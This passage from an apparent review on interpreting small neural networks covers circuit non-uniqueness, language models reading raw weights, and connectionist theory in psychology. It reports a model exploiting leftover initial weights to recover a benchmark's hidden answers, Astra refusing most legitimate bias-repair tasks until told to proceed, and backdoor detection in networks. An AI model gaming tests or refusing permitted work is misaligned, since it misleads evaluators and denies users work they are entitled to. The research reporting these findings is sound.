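For weights of 2 and 2 this is 8v, and for 4 and 1 it is 17v, although both networks behave identically without noise. The balanced version also has the smallest sum of squared weights, so weight decay favours it. In the linear networks, minimising this kind of sum determines which stimuli have similar hidden activity, although the pattern can still be rotated among the units. In the digit networks, noise in the weights likewise did more harm after units were rescaled or duplicated, or after idle units were added.

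Small starting weights and weight decay should therefore make hidden layers more comparable across training runs, but they don't make individual weights comparable. Individual weights also differed between the versions of NETtalk and between Timme's drinking networks.

### One network, many explanations

None of this matters for explaining one particular network, since its weights are known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network has only one explanation that meets the usual standards. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation.

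They examined two common strategies. One looks for a *circuit*, a subset of the units and connections that can perform the network's task on its own, and then works out what the circuit computes. A circuit's error is the share of inputs for which its output differs from the whole network's. To interpret a circuit, they assigned each unit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activity.

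The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps in the network. An experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces the activity of some units with their activity on a second input. The experimenter also runs the algorithm on the first input, giving the corresponding step its value for the second. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

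The earlier exclusive-or network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2 h2, is small enough to do this by hand. We count the output as on when y is above 0.5. Three algorithms compute the right answer:

- **"Or" but not "and".** Match "at least one input is on" to h1 and "both are on" to h2. Every replacement gives the same answer in the network and the algorithm. For example, if one input is on and we give h2 the value it has when both are on, y becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The output is off, as the algorithm requires.
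- **Count the inputs and respond if the count is 1.** This also scores 100 per cent if we match the count to h1 and h2 together and always replace both.
- **First without second, or second without first.** This fails. If we start with only the first input on and take "first without second" from a run with only the second input on, the algorithm's answer changes to off. In the network, both runs have h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the replacement changes nothing and the output stays on.

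The test therefore rejects one algorithm that gives all the right answers but accepts two others. The two that pass don't contradict each other, since counting describes the pair of units and the other algorithm describes each unit separately. But the counting algorithm passes too easily. Replacing the whole hidden layer with its values from another input always produces that input's output, so any algorithm whose single intermediate step determines the answer would pass.

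Méloux and colleagues' main example was an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits with no error. These had an average of 535.8 logical interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. Starting from algorithms, they found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to parts of the network with perfect accuracy. In a second small network, they found 59 circuits with no error, which had 114,230 interpretations in all. Of the 56 candidate formulas for that network, 4 passed the interchange test.

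Some of these interpretations may differ only in wording. In the two-unit network, we can describe h1 by its on state, "at least one input is on", or by its off state, "neither input is on". With the same choice for h2, this gives four descriptions of one computation. Other interpretations differ in substance, because two circuits can include different units.

The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found significantly more equivalent circuits in small networks with wider hidden layers. Encouraging sparse weights was only weakly related to having a unique circuit, so a weight penalty alone will not solve the problem.

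*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason for the growth. Every added unit or connection multiplies the number of possible circuits. Many of these circuits will by chance send nearly the same total to the output, and they all produce the same response if the network's decision has some margin.

Researchers have also found this in language models, though they disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures perform the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when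 it was high. This is consistent with the idea that r rival circuits depend on how the model makes the decision, but it conflicts with the simplest version of the margin argument, since a confident answer has a larger margin and should therefore allow more alternatives.

### Which rivals the replies remove

Méloux and colleagues discuss three replies: that explanations needn't be unique if they are useful, that stricter criteria could exclude the rivals, and that an explanation should have to pass several different kinds of test. The example network with two copies of H1 shows how these work. If we silence some hidden units and keep the others, three circuits give all eight responses correctly:

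| Units kept | All responses correct | Fewest units | Same output values | The other units can't produce escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1a and H2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| H1b and H2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| H1a, H1b and H2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits are equally good for predicting the network's responses, but not for controlling it. Someone who believes that escape runs through H1a alone will wrongly expect silencing H1a to stop it. Requiring explanations to support control therefore rules out those that mistake a sufficient pathway for the only one. It does not rule out explanations that differ only in wording, or pairs like "or but not and" and counting, which describe the same units in more or less detail. These remaining differences are harmless because they don't matter in use.

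The usual stricter criterion is to prefer the smallest circuit. Here that rules out the full circuit, which is the most accurate description, and leaves a tie between the other two. Requiring the same output values, not just the same responses, keeps only the full circuit, because Escape falls from 4 to 2 when one copy is missing. Requiring *completeness*, which means that the rest of the network can't do the job without the circuit, also keeps only the full circuit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension and that there may be no circuit that satisfies all three.

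Two forum posts test whether such criteria can single out one circuit in a trained network. *how far can observation take us* repeats the search for circuits in an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of two tanh units. Several circuits were perfect, and some of these had equally few connections but not the same ones, so counting connections did not decide between them. Adding noise to the inputs or using inputs far outside the training range did not either. In a version of the network trained without noise, one circuit was more robust to noise and another did better on unusual inputs.

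The later post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, replaced activities inside and outside each circuit with those from another input. Several circuits still had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. The scores that measured the influence of the rest of the network, including completeness, picked out a single set of units, but circuits with the same units and different connections still had equal scores. One toy network can't show that this happens in general, although the result agrees with H1a and H1b, where the decisive evidence also came from the units left out of the circuit.

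When a reading describes an algorithm, the important restriction is on how the algorithm's steps may be matched to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching function can be non-linear and arbitrarily complicated. Such a function can do the computing itself, so a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Allowing only linear functions, or only matches to whole units, rules out these rival explanations, but it may also rule out a correct one if the network stores a step non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the function may be.

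Combining several kinds of evidence rules out explanations that pass one test only because of what that test can't detect. The weights rule out "escape depends only on H1a", since H1b has the same connections. Recording activity rules out a pathway that no stimulus activates, and silencing units in pairs reveals the backup. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also requires a circuit to be consistent, meaning that it recurs across examples of the same task, and specific, meaning that it doesn't serve other tasks equally well. In language models, circuits made of single neurons were specific but not consistent, while circuits made of larger components were consistent but not specific. Requiring an explanation to meet every criterion can therefore rule out all the candidates.

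For a small network, the problem is less serious than the counts suggest. The complete equations, with every weight included, describe the network exactly, and the only alternatives are rewritings that compute the same function. Competing descriptions appear when someone leaves out units to shorten the description or gives the units names. A reader who finds 85 perfect circuits can correctly report that the network has a lot of redundancy and list the units that can replace one another, without choosing one circuit as the real one.

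### Checks for a small network

An easy check is to reorder the hidden units at random, rescale the ReLU units or flip the tanh units, and repeat the analysis. Any conclusion that changes depended on how the weights were written down. The same check works when a language model reads the weights. When comparing two networks, it helps to put both in a standard form, for example by scaling each ReLU unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 1, then merging duplicate units and sorting the rest.

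The next step is to count the competing readings, which a computer can do quickly for ten hidden units by testing every subset on every stimulus. If several subsets pass, a reader should report all the smallest ones and test each by silencing the units outside it and, separately, the units inside it.

Retraining from new starting weights helps show whether a pattern is specific to one network. If danger inhibits eating in every retrained network, the task or the training procedure probably favours it. If this happens in only half of them, that reading can still be correct for the original network, but it doesn't explain how networks in general solve the task. Even a pattern that appears in 20 networks out of 20 could still be missing from up to 14 per cent of all training runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural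 Networks*, study how to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating it, which could help when the units don't match one to one.

Unseen stimuli test whether a reading describes the network or only the list of examples. The rule "eat if there is food, no risk and no danger" is right for all eight stimuli of the example network. If risk, R, can take values between 0 and 1, Eat is 4 − 4R when food is present and danger is absent, and Wait is 1, so the network goes on eating until risk reaches 0.75. The version with a weight of −4 from risk stops at 0.375. At a risk of 0.5, the first network eats and the second waits, although the original stimuli can't distinguish them. In a trained network, responses to intermediate stimuli may be accidents of the starting weights, so it's worth repeating this test on the retrained networks too.

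## How well language models read raw weights

A network's weights are a list of numbers, so anyone can paste them into a prompt and ask a language model what the network does. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is surprisingly good at answering this question. They gave it the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99 per cent confidence. It also recognised the networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, without a list of games to choose from. Takehi and colleagues call reading, editing and writing weights in this way *weight-space programming*.

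Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that some of the team's eight experiments gave Astra only the raw weights, while others let it write Python programs. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the team with releasing complete logs, but notes that some of the results are based on three or four correct answers.

A language model reading weights without tools could identify the right game or data set in two ways. It may trace how activity passes from the inputs through the hidden units to the outputs, as a person can do by hand for the example network. Or it may do some arithmetic on the weights nearest the inputs and outputs, then match the result to a game or data set it learned about in training.

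### What the first layer gives away

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute. They showed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each of the four game networks three times, and each model named the game correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models fell to chance. The answers therefore depend on how the weights are arranged and can't be guessed from the network's size alone.

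The arrangement of the weights is unusually informative in these networks. Each network takes a grid of 10 by 10 cells in five channels, which the prompt labels (the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame). These 500 inputs feed 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights come from an input whose position and meaning are known.

During training, a weight changes only when its sending unit is active. If a kind of object never appears in a cell, the input for that kind of object in that cell is always 0, and its 32 weights keep their small starting values. Weights from cells where objects did appear usually grow, so the size of the weights leaving each cell roughly shows where each kind of object appeared during training.

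A person can read this map too. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to compute the size of the 32 weights leaving each input (the square root of the sum of their squares) and plotted the results as heatmaps. Breakout's paddle shows up as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. Astra had to do something similar without running code. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) found that Astra can recognise pictures in lists of numbers. They gave it the colour values of a small image as plain text, without the image's width or height, and it correctly guessed that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

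Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own, so that Astra could not have seen the weights before. They asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous; the name of the game | The agent whacks a mole with the "do nothing" action |
| An asteroid falls towards a moving spaceship | A goal on the bottom row, moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | The spaceship fires the hazards |
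| A shooter that stays on the middle row | Targets above and below; in one run, that "up" and "down" fire at them | A missed shot comes back round the other side |

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it was reading this network and not just recalling the game. But it recovered the games' layout much better than their mechanics. In all three runs it described the asteroid game's board nearly correctly but called the game Frogger.

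Some of the mechanics are not in the weights. A game-playing network turns a scene into an action, and it can do this without representing who fired a bullet. The weights do have to encode when to whack, because the network must output that action when the agent stands on a mole. Astra would have had to follow the weights from the agent and mole inputs through two hidden layers to the whacking action to find this. It instead based its answer on the action's bias, which was the lowest, and concluded that the agent avoids whacking.

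Smaller models can do some of this. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, could interpret a game network. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times on the four networks, and it named the game in just under 40 per cent of the runs, compared with 15 per cent for shuffled weights.

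### Unlabelled inputs and familiar templates

When inputs have no labels or layout, a reader has to work out what each one means from other evidence. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested Opus 5.5 on this with four networks that play Atari games. Their inputs are the 128 bytes of the console's memory, whose order does not reflect positions on the screen. Opus correctly named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man.

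Opus looked for bytes with unusually large outgoing weights and compared them with what it recalled of published memory maps, which list, for example, the byte that holds the ball's position in Breakout. It also found the prominent bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no map that matched them. So it identified the important inputs from the weights, but relied mostly on recall to interpret them.

Kundu also trained networks on four simple control tasks, adding unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. Opus usually guessed the task from this shape, although the weights contained evidence that some inputs were unused. The first version had 8 inputs and 4 outputs, the same as a well-known task called LunarLander, and Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the shape to 10 inputs and 5 outputs, Opus named another benchmark with that shape in 21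 of 28 attempts. The other seven replies mentioned unused inputs or padding, and all seven were correct. One of them had found that several inputs still had their starting weights.

Ahmed (2026) designed a sharper test in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Opus received the weights of networks that classified small images and had about 125,000 parameters, without any tools or class names. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus named the data set and pointed to a real pattern in the output weights that separates these two groups.

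Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change the network's computation, so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still found that these four outputs belong together, but it named them as if the usual order applied, taking automobile and truck for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. A reader that had traced each output back to the features of the images would not have needed the order. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with those from Ahmed's other networks. One of them classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, and Opus took it for a network trained on animal photographs. It labelled the output for trees "frog" because a dark green feature excites that output.

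The arithmetic in these replies was often good. One network had learned black-and-white Japanese characters, although the prompt described its input as a colour image. If the three colour channels always carry the same values, training changes their weights by the same amounts, so the differences between those weights stay at their starting values. Each first-layer unit has 27 incoming weights, which the software starts at random between −1/√27 and 1/√27, or about ±0.192, so two weights can initially differ by at most 0.385. Opus found no larger difference between channels and correctly concluded that the images were grey. The test is not conclusive, however, because two networks that had learned only a little from colour photographs also stayed below the limit. Opus then wrongly named the dataset as MNIST, the most familiar set of black-and-white characters, which contains handwritten digits.

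Ahmed concludes that these results come from local arithmetic and familiarity with the data sets, with no sign of tracing through the middle layers. However, a single forward pass through one of these networks takes nearly three million multiplications, because each filter is applied at many positions in the image. Ahmed acknowledges that nobody could be expected to do this by hand in one reply. A fair test of tracing therefore needs a smaller network.

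### Planted relationships in small networks

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, provide this test. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained tanh networks to predict the log-odds of death within a month. Ten of the 20 inputs were clinical facts such as age. The other ten were made-up laboratory values, so medical knowledge could not help with any relationship that involved them. Into the data for some networks they planted one of two relationships:

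- a threshold, where risk rises by 0.9 for every unit of laboratory value 3 above 6
- an interaction, where risk rises by up to 1.6, but only if laboratory values 5 and 8 are both high

Astra received the weights and had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted the planted relationship as recovered if it appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half its strength in the network. They also included networks with no planted relationship, for which the table gives R², a measure of how well the formula matched the network. R² is 1 for a perfect match and negative if the formula does worse than always predicting the average.

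| Weights | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered | R² with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −0.21 to 0.87 |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −0.54 to 0.88 |

Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in 12 of 12 runs with the smallest networks (353 weights), 5 of 6 with the middle ones and 4 of 6 with the largest. In six of the runs with the smallest networks, the relationship had only half the usual strength. With larger networks, Astra gave very different formulas in repeated runs on the same network.

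Astra's replies show why it failed. It could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it set every input to a middle value and calculated the slope of the output there. This is the local-gain calculation for tanh units, and Astra got the slopes right. But a formula made only of slopes is linear, and neither planted relationship is linear. Liu and Yang measured the threshold by comparing the effects of raising value 3 from 5 to 9 and from 1 to 5. The planted relationship gives 2.7 for the first and 0 for the second, while a linear formula gives the same number for both.

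In a further test on two networks of 105 weights, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them, without changing what the networks computed. Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strengths (2.44 after the change against 2.35 before, and 1.71 against 1.72). Its formulas still matched the networks closely, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.96.

Reordering the hidden units would be a weak test on its own, because it doesn't change the total size of the weights leaving an input. But Astra could not have produced formulas this accurate from sizes alone, since sizes don't show a weight's sign or where a threshold lies. Astra also had no familiar template for a made-up laboratory value, so the best explanation is that it worked out what these small networks compute.

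### Where tracing breaks down

Depth, as well as size, may have contributed to the decline. With 20 inputs and one output, a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units has 353 weights and biases. No network with one hidden layer has exactly 1,217 or 3,457, so the larger networks were also deeper. With each extra layer, the reader has to carry more intermediate results from one step to the next.

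Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, found that this chaining is the hard part. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers (about 2,000 parameters each) from their weights. In a preliminary test, the language model learned to compute a single weighted sum. Its accuracy stayed near 10 per cent for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92 per cent.

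When the model had to compute a whole feedforward block in one pass, its accuracy stopped at 45 per cent. The block adds its result to its own input, so a classifier can reach 45.1 per cent from the input alone, without using the weights, and the model had learned this shortcut. Kabra and colleagues then split the task into five passes, one for each set of weighted sums, and used ordinary code to compute the non-linear steps and carry results between passes. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99 per cent.

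This model was small and specially trained, and Astra can reason at length before answering, so their limits are not directly comparable. But both studies suggest the same bottleneck. Astra's attempts without tools took 23 to 62 minutes and became unreliable at a few thousand weights.

Noticing that a network is unusual is easier than working out what it does. Kabra and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about faults in weights, such as units that never activate. They then tested it on networks with a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a secret trigger, though its training had not included backdoors. The model distinguished these networks from clean ones with a score of 0.93 for the simplest kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of the simplest backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of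 the clean networks. Goworek and colleagues found the same gap between noticing and explaining when they tested Astra on much larger networks. Shown two language models of 190 million parameters, Astra identified the one with a backdoor from early in training in all 10 runs, but never found the trigger.

### A calculator, and predictions without weights

When Liu and Yang gave Astra a tool that ran calculations in Python, network size no longer affected whether it found what was planted. It succeeded in all 39 runs, even when the network had 38,401 weights, and the strengths in its formulas were between 0.85 and 1.11 times the true ones. In 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, it raised no false alarms. A typical run took 13 minutes, less than any of the attempts without tools.

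In 12 of those 39 runs, Astra could not see the weights. It could only choose inputs and receive the network's predictions, yet it did as well as in the runs where the tool also held the weights. This is not very surprising, because a computer can vary value 3 from 0 to 10 and record where the prediction starts to rise. With 20 inputs and a smooth function, it can also try every pair of laboratory values. The tool could run the same experiments when it held the weights, so the comparison shows that the weights added no measurable benefit once Astra could experiment freely.

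Liu and Yang asked what function each network computes, and enough predictions can show that. But predictions can't show which units and weights carry a stimulus to a response. Only reading the weights or silencing units can show whether escape in the example network runs through H1 or through two copies of it.

Astra did worst at editing the weights, the only task that required them. Liu and Yang trained a network on records missing many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. It then had to edit the weights to raise the group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. In all three runs with the calculator, it turned one hidden unit into a switch for the group. This raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but also changed other patients' by 0.2 on average.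 A script Liu and Yang wrote for this edit used the same idea, took 0.2 seconds and did slightly better.

A script also found the group from predictions alone in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra designed its own search and got the limit right. A few lines of code may be enough for someone with a small network and a definite question, but a language model is more useful when the question is still open.

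The wording of the prompt also affects whether the model attempts the task. With no tools and only the instruction "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing such distortions. It argued, for example, that nobody can say a group's risk is too low without a standard of comparison, which is correct, but a sensible standard was easy to choose. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to pick the most defensible option and continue, it declined none of 24. A test that counted refusals as failures to read the weights would have underestimated the model's ability.

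Even an accurate reading can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Networks trained on the threshold also contained interactions between value 3 and other laboratory values that Liu and Yang had not planted, and Astra reported these correctly. Three networks trained on different samples from the same patients had the same interactions, so a pattern that recurs after retraining can still be an artefact of training.

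### Written networks and trained networks

Astra can also write weights, and the networks it writes are much easier to read than trained ones. Goworek and colleagues asked it to write a network that plays Breakout, without tools or training, and compared the result with a network trained by PPO, a standard method of learning from rewards.

| | Written by Astra | Trained by PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4 per cent | Nearly all |
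| Median size of the weights in use | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Less than 9 |

Only six of the 32 first-layer units in the written network do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict where it will land. The next layer moves the paddle there, with weights so large that its units act as switches. Astra and Opus each translated the weights back into a Python program, a form of rule extraction. They could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

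This worked because the weights had been written to carry out a program. A trained network isn't written to a plan, and its many small weights may all contribute a little. The example network, in which ten of the seventeen numbers are zero, was also written rather than trained, so reading it correctly doesn't show that a language model can read a trained network of the same size.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) shows the difference on a larger scale with WEBench, a set of 210 tasks that involve reading, repairing, merging or building small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run each network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts, or 83 per cent.

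| What determines the right answer | All tasks | Reading tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 40 of 40 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 20 of 20 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't see | 514 of 742 | 65 of 126 |

Some of the successes are clear cases of tracing. In one set of recurrent networks, each network had about 20 units that formed six counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each network's output took to repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, but a single run showed only 1,024. Astra found each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It got all 20 answers right without running any of the networks. Analysing weights with code can therefore be enough, without any predictions, if the weights determine the answer.

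Of the 243 failures, 241 involved networks that had learned their weights from data. In one reading task, Astra had to match the shuffled outputs of a photograph classifier to 12 breeds of cat and dog. When it received the names of three outputs or none, it passed 2 of 12 attempts. It relied on how similar the outputs' weights were, much as Opus had with CIFAR-10, and swapping one pair of look-alike breeds was enough to fail an attempt.

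In an early version of some tasks, training had left a few weights at their random starting values. Astra used these to recover the state of the random number generator and then the hidden answers, instead of working them out from the trained weights. After the researchers removed such leaks, Astra's passes on the task of naming outputs fell from four of five to none of five. A correct answer is good evidence that a model can read weights only if there was no easier way to get the answer from them.

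Many of Astra's failures came from untested assumptions. On tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41 per cent of the time when it never ran the network and 20 per cent of the time when it did. The tasks differed between the two groups, so this doesn't prove that running the network would have helped. But in the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined closely, Astra had either not checked its assumption or used a check that could not reveal the mistake.

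Newer models do much better. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven other models 30 attempts from the ten tasks on which Astra had done worst. Fifteen of the 30 depended on photographs the models could not see.

| Model | All 30 attempts passed | Attempts with unseen photographs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 of 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 of 15 |
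| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 of 15 |

None of the three open-weight models passed more than 20 per cent. The selection exaggerates the improvement, because some of GPT-6 Astra's failures were probably bad luck. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of all its attempts at these ten tasks, still far below the 97 per cent of its successor, which came out within months.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on the ten reading tasks of *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), and Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. This separate benchmark lets models analyze the network with code but not run it. Both benchmarks let them compute, so neither shows how large a network the newest models can trace unaided. The limit of a few thousand weights comes from GPT-6 Astra and may already be out of date.

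## What a readable network explains about behaviour

A reading explains how one network turns stimuli into responses. Most psychologists build networks because they want to know how a person or an animal does this, and the reading alone can't tell them. (Timme avoids the problem by treating the drinking networks as the organisms under study.)

Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same responses, and *strongly equivalent* if they also compute them in the same way. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. Children learn to multiply digit by digit, while a calculator, by Berkeley's account, repeatedly halves one number and doubles the other. For 13 × 12, halving without remainders gives 13, 6, 3 and 1, and doubling gives 12, 24, 48 and 96. The calculator then adds the doubled numbers that are paired with odd ones, and 12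 + 48 + 96 = 156. A child gets the same answer by a different method, so the two are only weakly equivalent, and someone who took the calculator apart would learn nothing about how children multiply.

The example network is weakly equivalent to the network with direct connections and no hidden layer. The two give the same response to any values of danger, food and risk, not just to the original eight stimuli. The ReLUs only change values of Escape and Eat that would otherwise be negative, and Wait, at 1, is higher than those with or without the ReLUs. If an animal behaved like this, no experiment that only varied these three inputs and recorded the response could show whether the animal had a hidden stage.

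### McCloskey's argument

Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they can help people develop theories. A theory has to identify which properties of a system matter. A trained network may succeed because of its number of hidden units, its learning procedure or the way its designer coded the stimuli, and the designer may not have meant any of these as a claim about people.

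Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, imagines a historian who trains a network to predict the outcome of past uprisings from political and economic conditions. The network predicts the French Revolution and the others correctly, but it doesn't contain a theory of revolution. Green assumes that nobody can interpret the hidden units. A historian who could read them might find that two conditions matter only in combination. That would be a useful hypothesis, but the historian would still need to test it on other uprisings.

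As Green describes it, McCloskey proposes using networks as something like animal models. Researchers experiment on rats when they can't experiment on people, then generalise the results. Networks are even more convenient, because the researcher knows their exact structure and can damage them at will.

Green argues that similar physiologies and evolutionary histories give us a reason to expect the same laws of conditioning in rats and people, but that we have no such reason with networks. Green also argues that running a network is a mathematical derivation and not an experiment, since the result could not have been different. This is true, but people often can't foresee the result of a derivation. The lack of a shared history is the more serious objection, so anyone who generalises from a network needs separate evidence that the organism works the same way.

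### Explaining by general principles

Mark Seidenberg replied in 1993 that the explanation lies in general principles rather than particular units. As Goldsmith (1998) summarises the argument in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, a descriptive theory organises the findings about one task, whereas an explanatory theory derives them from a few concepts with independent support. In connectionism these would be principles of learning and representation that apply to many tasks, such as that similar stimuli tend to share weights. McClelland (1988) had already argued in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* that modelling can reveal what such principles imply for experiments.

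Goldsmith adds that theories come from scientists rather than from models. The modeller works with the network, often treating it as an experimental subject, and then writes down what seems to matter.

Goldsmith's example is a study of deep dyslexia by David Plaut and Tim Shallice (1993). People with this reading disorder make visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot", and errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog". An earlier network by Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice made both kinds of error when damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied its task, architecture, training and testing, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. All the versions had learned *attractors*, stable patterns of activity for familiar meanings, towards which nearby patterns move. The attractors therefore explain the errors better than any detail that differed between the versions.

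On this view, "danger suppresses eating as well as driving escape" could be a claim about animals, but "H1 carries danger to escape" is not. Varying the design shows which claims hold for networks in general, but not whether they hold for brains, because every version may share a feature that brains lack. Berkeley accepts that backpropagation is biologically implausible, but suggests that trained networks may resemble minds more than an engineer's elegant designs do, because evolution also finds untidy solutions that work. However, a task can have many untidy solutions, and Berkeley's argument gives little reason to expect training and evolution to find the same one.

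### One route or two

Reading aloud is a good test of both positions. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart defends the theory that people have two routes from print to speech. They need one to look up whole words, for exceptions such as "yacht", and the other to apply general rules, for made-up words such as "slint". Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could read both kinds of word correctly.

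Seidenberg and McClelland's one-route network (1989) read made-up words poorly. In response, Plaut, McClelland and colleagues designed better codes for spelling and sound in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (1996). Coltheart discusses a 1993 version that, according to its designers, read both exception words and made-up words correctly. If it did, it refutes the claim that one procedure can't read both.

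When Bullinaria's network was damaged, it tended to give exception words a regular pronunciation, as people with surface dyslexia do. This match does not show that people use one procedure for both regular and exception words, because the two-route theory also explains the errors. In that theory, patients with damage to the route for whole words pronounce "pint" by rule, so that it rhymes with "mint". The network could therefore match the patients' errors through a pathway that people don't have.

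Reading the network's hidden layer is also inconclusive. Coltheart distinguishes the *network architecture*, which the designer chooses, from the *functional architecture*, the division of labour that training produces. Plaut and McClelland looked in the 1993 network for hidden units devoted to exception words and found none. Coltheart points out that the network had 100 hidden units and about 700 exception words to learn, too few units for each word to have its own. With more hidden units, training might have produced a different division of labour. Starting weights can also affect the division of labour, and researchers can interpret the same network in several ways.

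McCloskey's caution is justified, since neither the matching errors nor the missing word units show how people read. Seidenberg's reply also has some merit. The network showed that a supposedly impossible theory was possible, and its principles linked two seemingly separate findings, the effects of a word's frequency and of how consistently similar spellings are pronounced. Coltheart concludes that if both kinds of model can do the task, researchers should find where their predictions differ and test those predictions on human readers.

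Coltheart prefers networks in which the psychologist sets the functional architecture by hand, as Cohen and colleagues did with the two pathways of their Stroop model. The psychologist then starts with a theory and uses the network to test whether it is complete enough to work. Researchers can still find theories that nobody had thought of by studying trained networks. Berkeley proposes that if every network that learns a task becomes sensitive to the same property of the stimuli, researchers should test whether people are sensitive to it too.

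### Evidence that links a model to an organism

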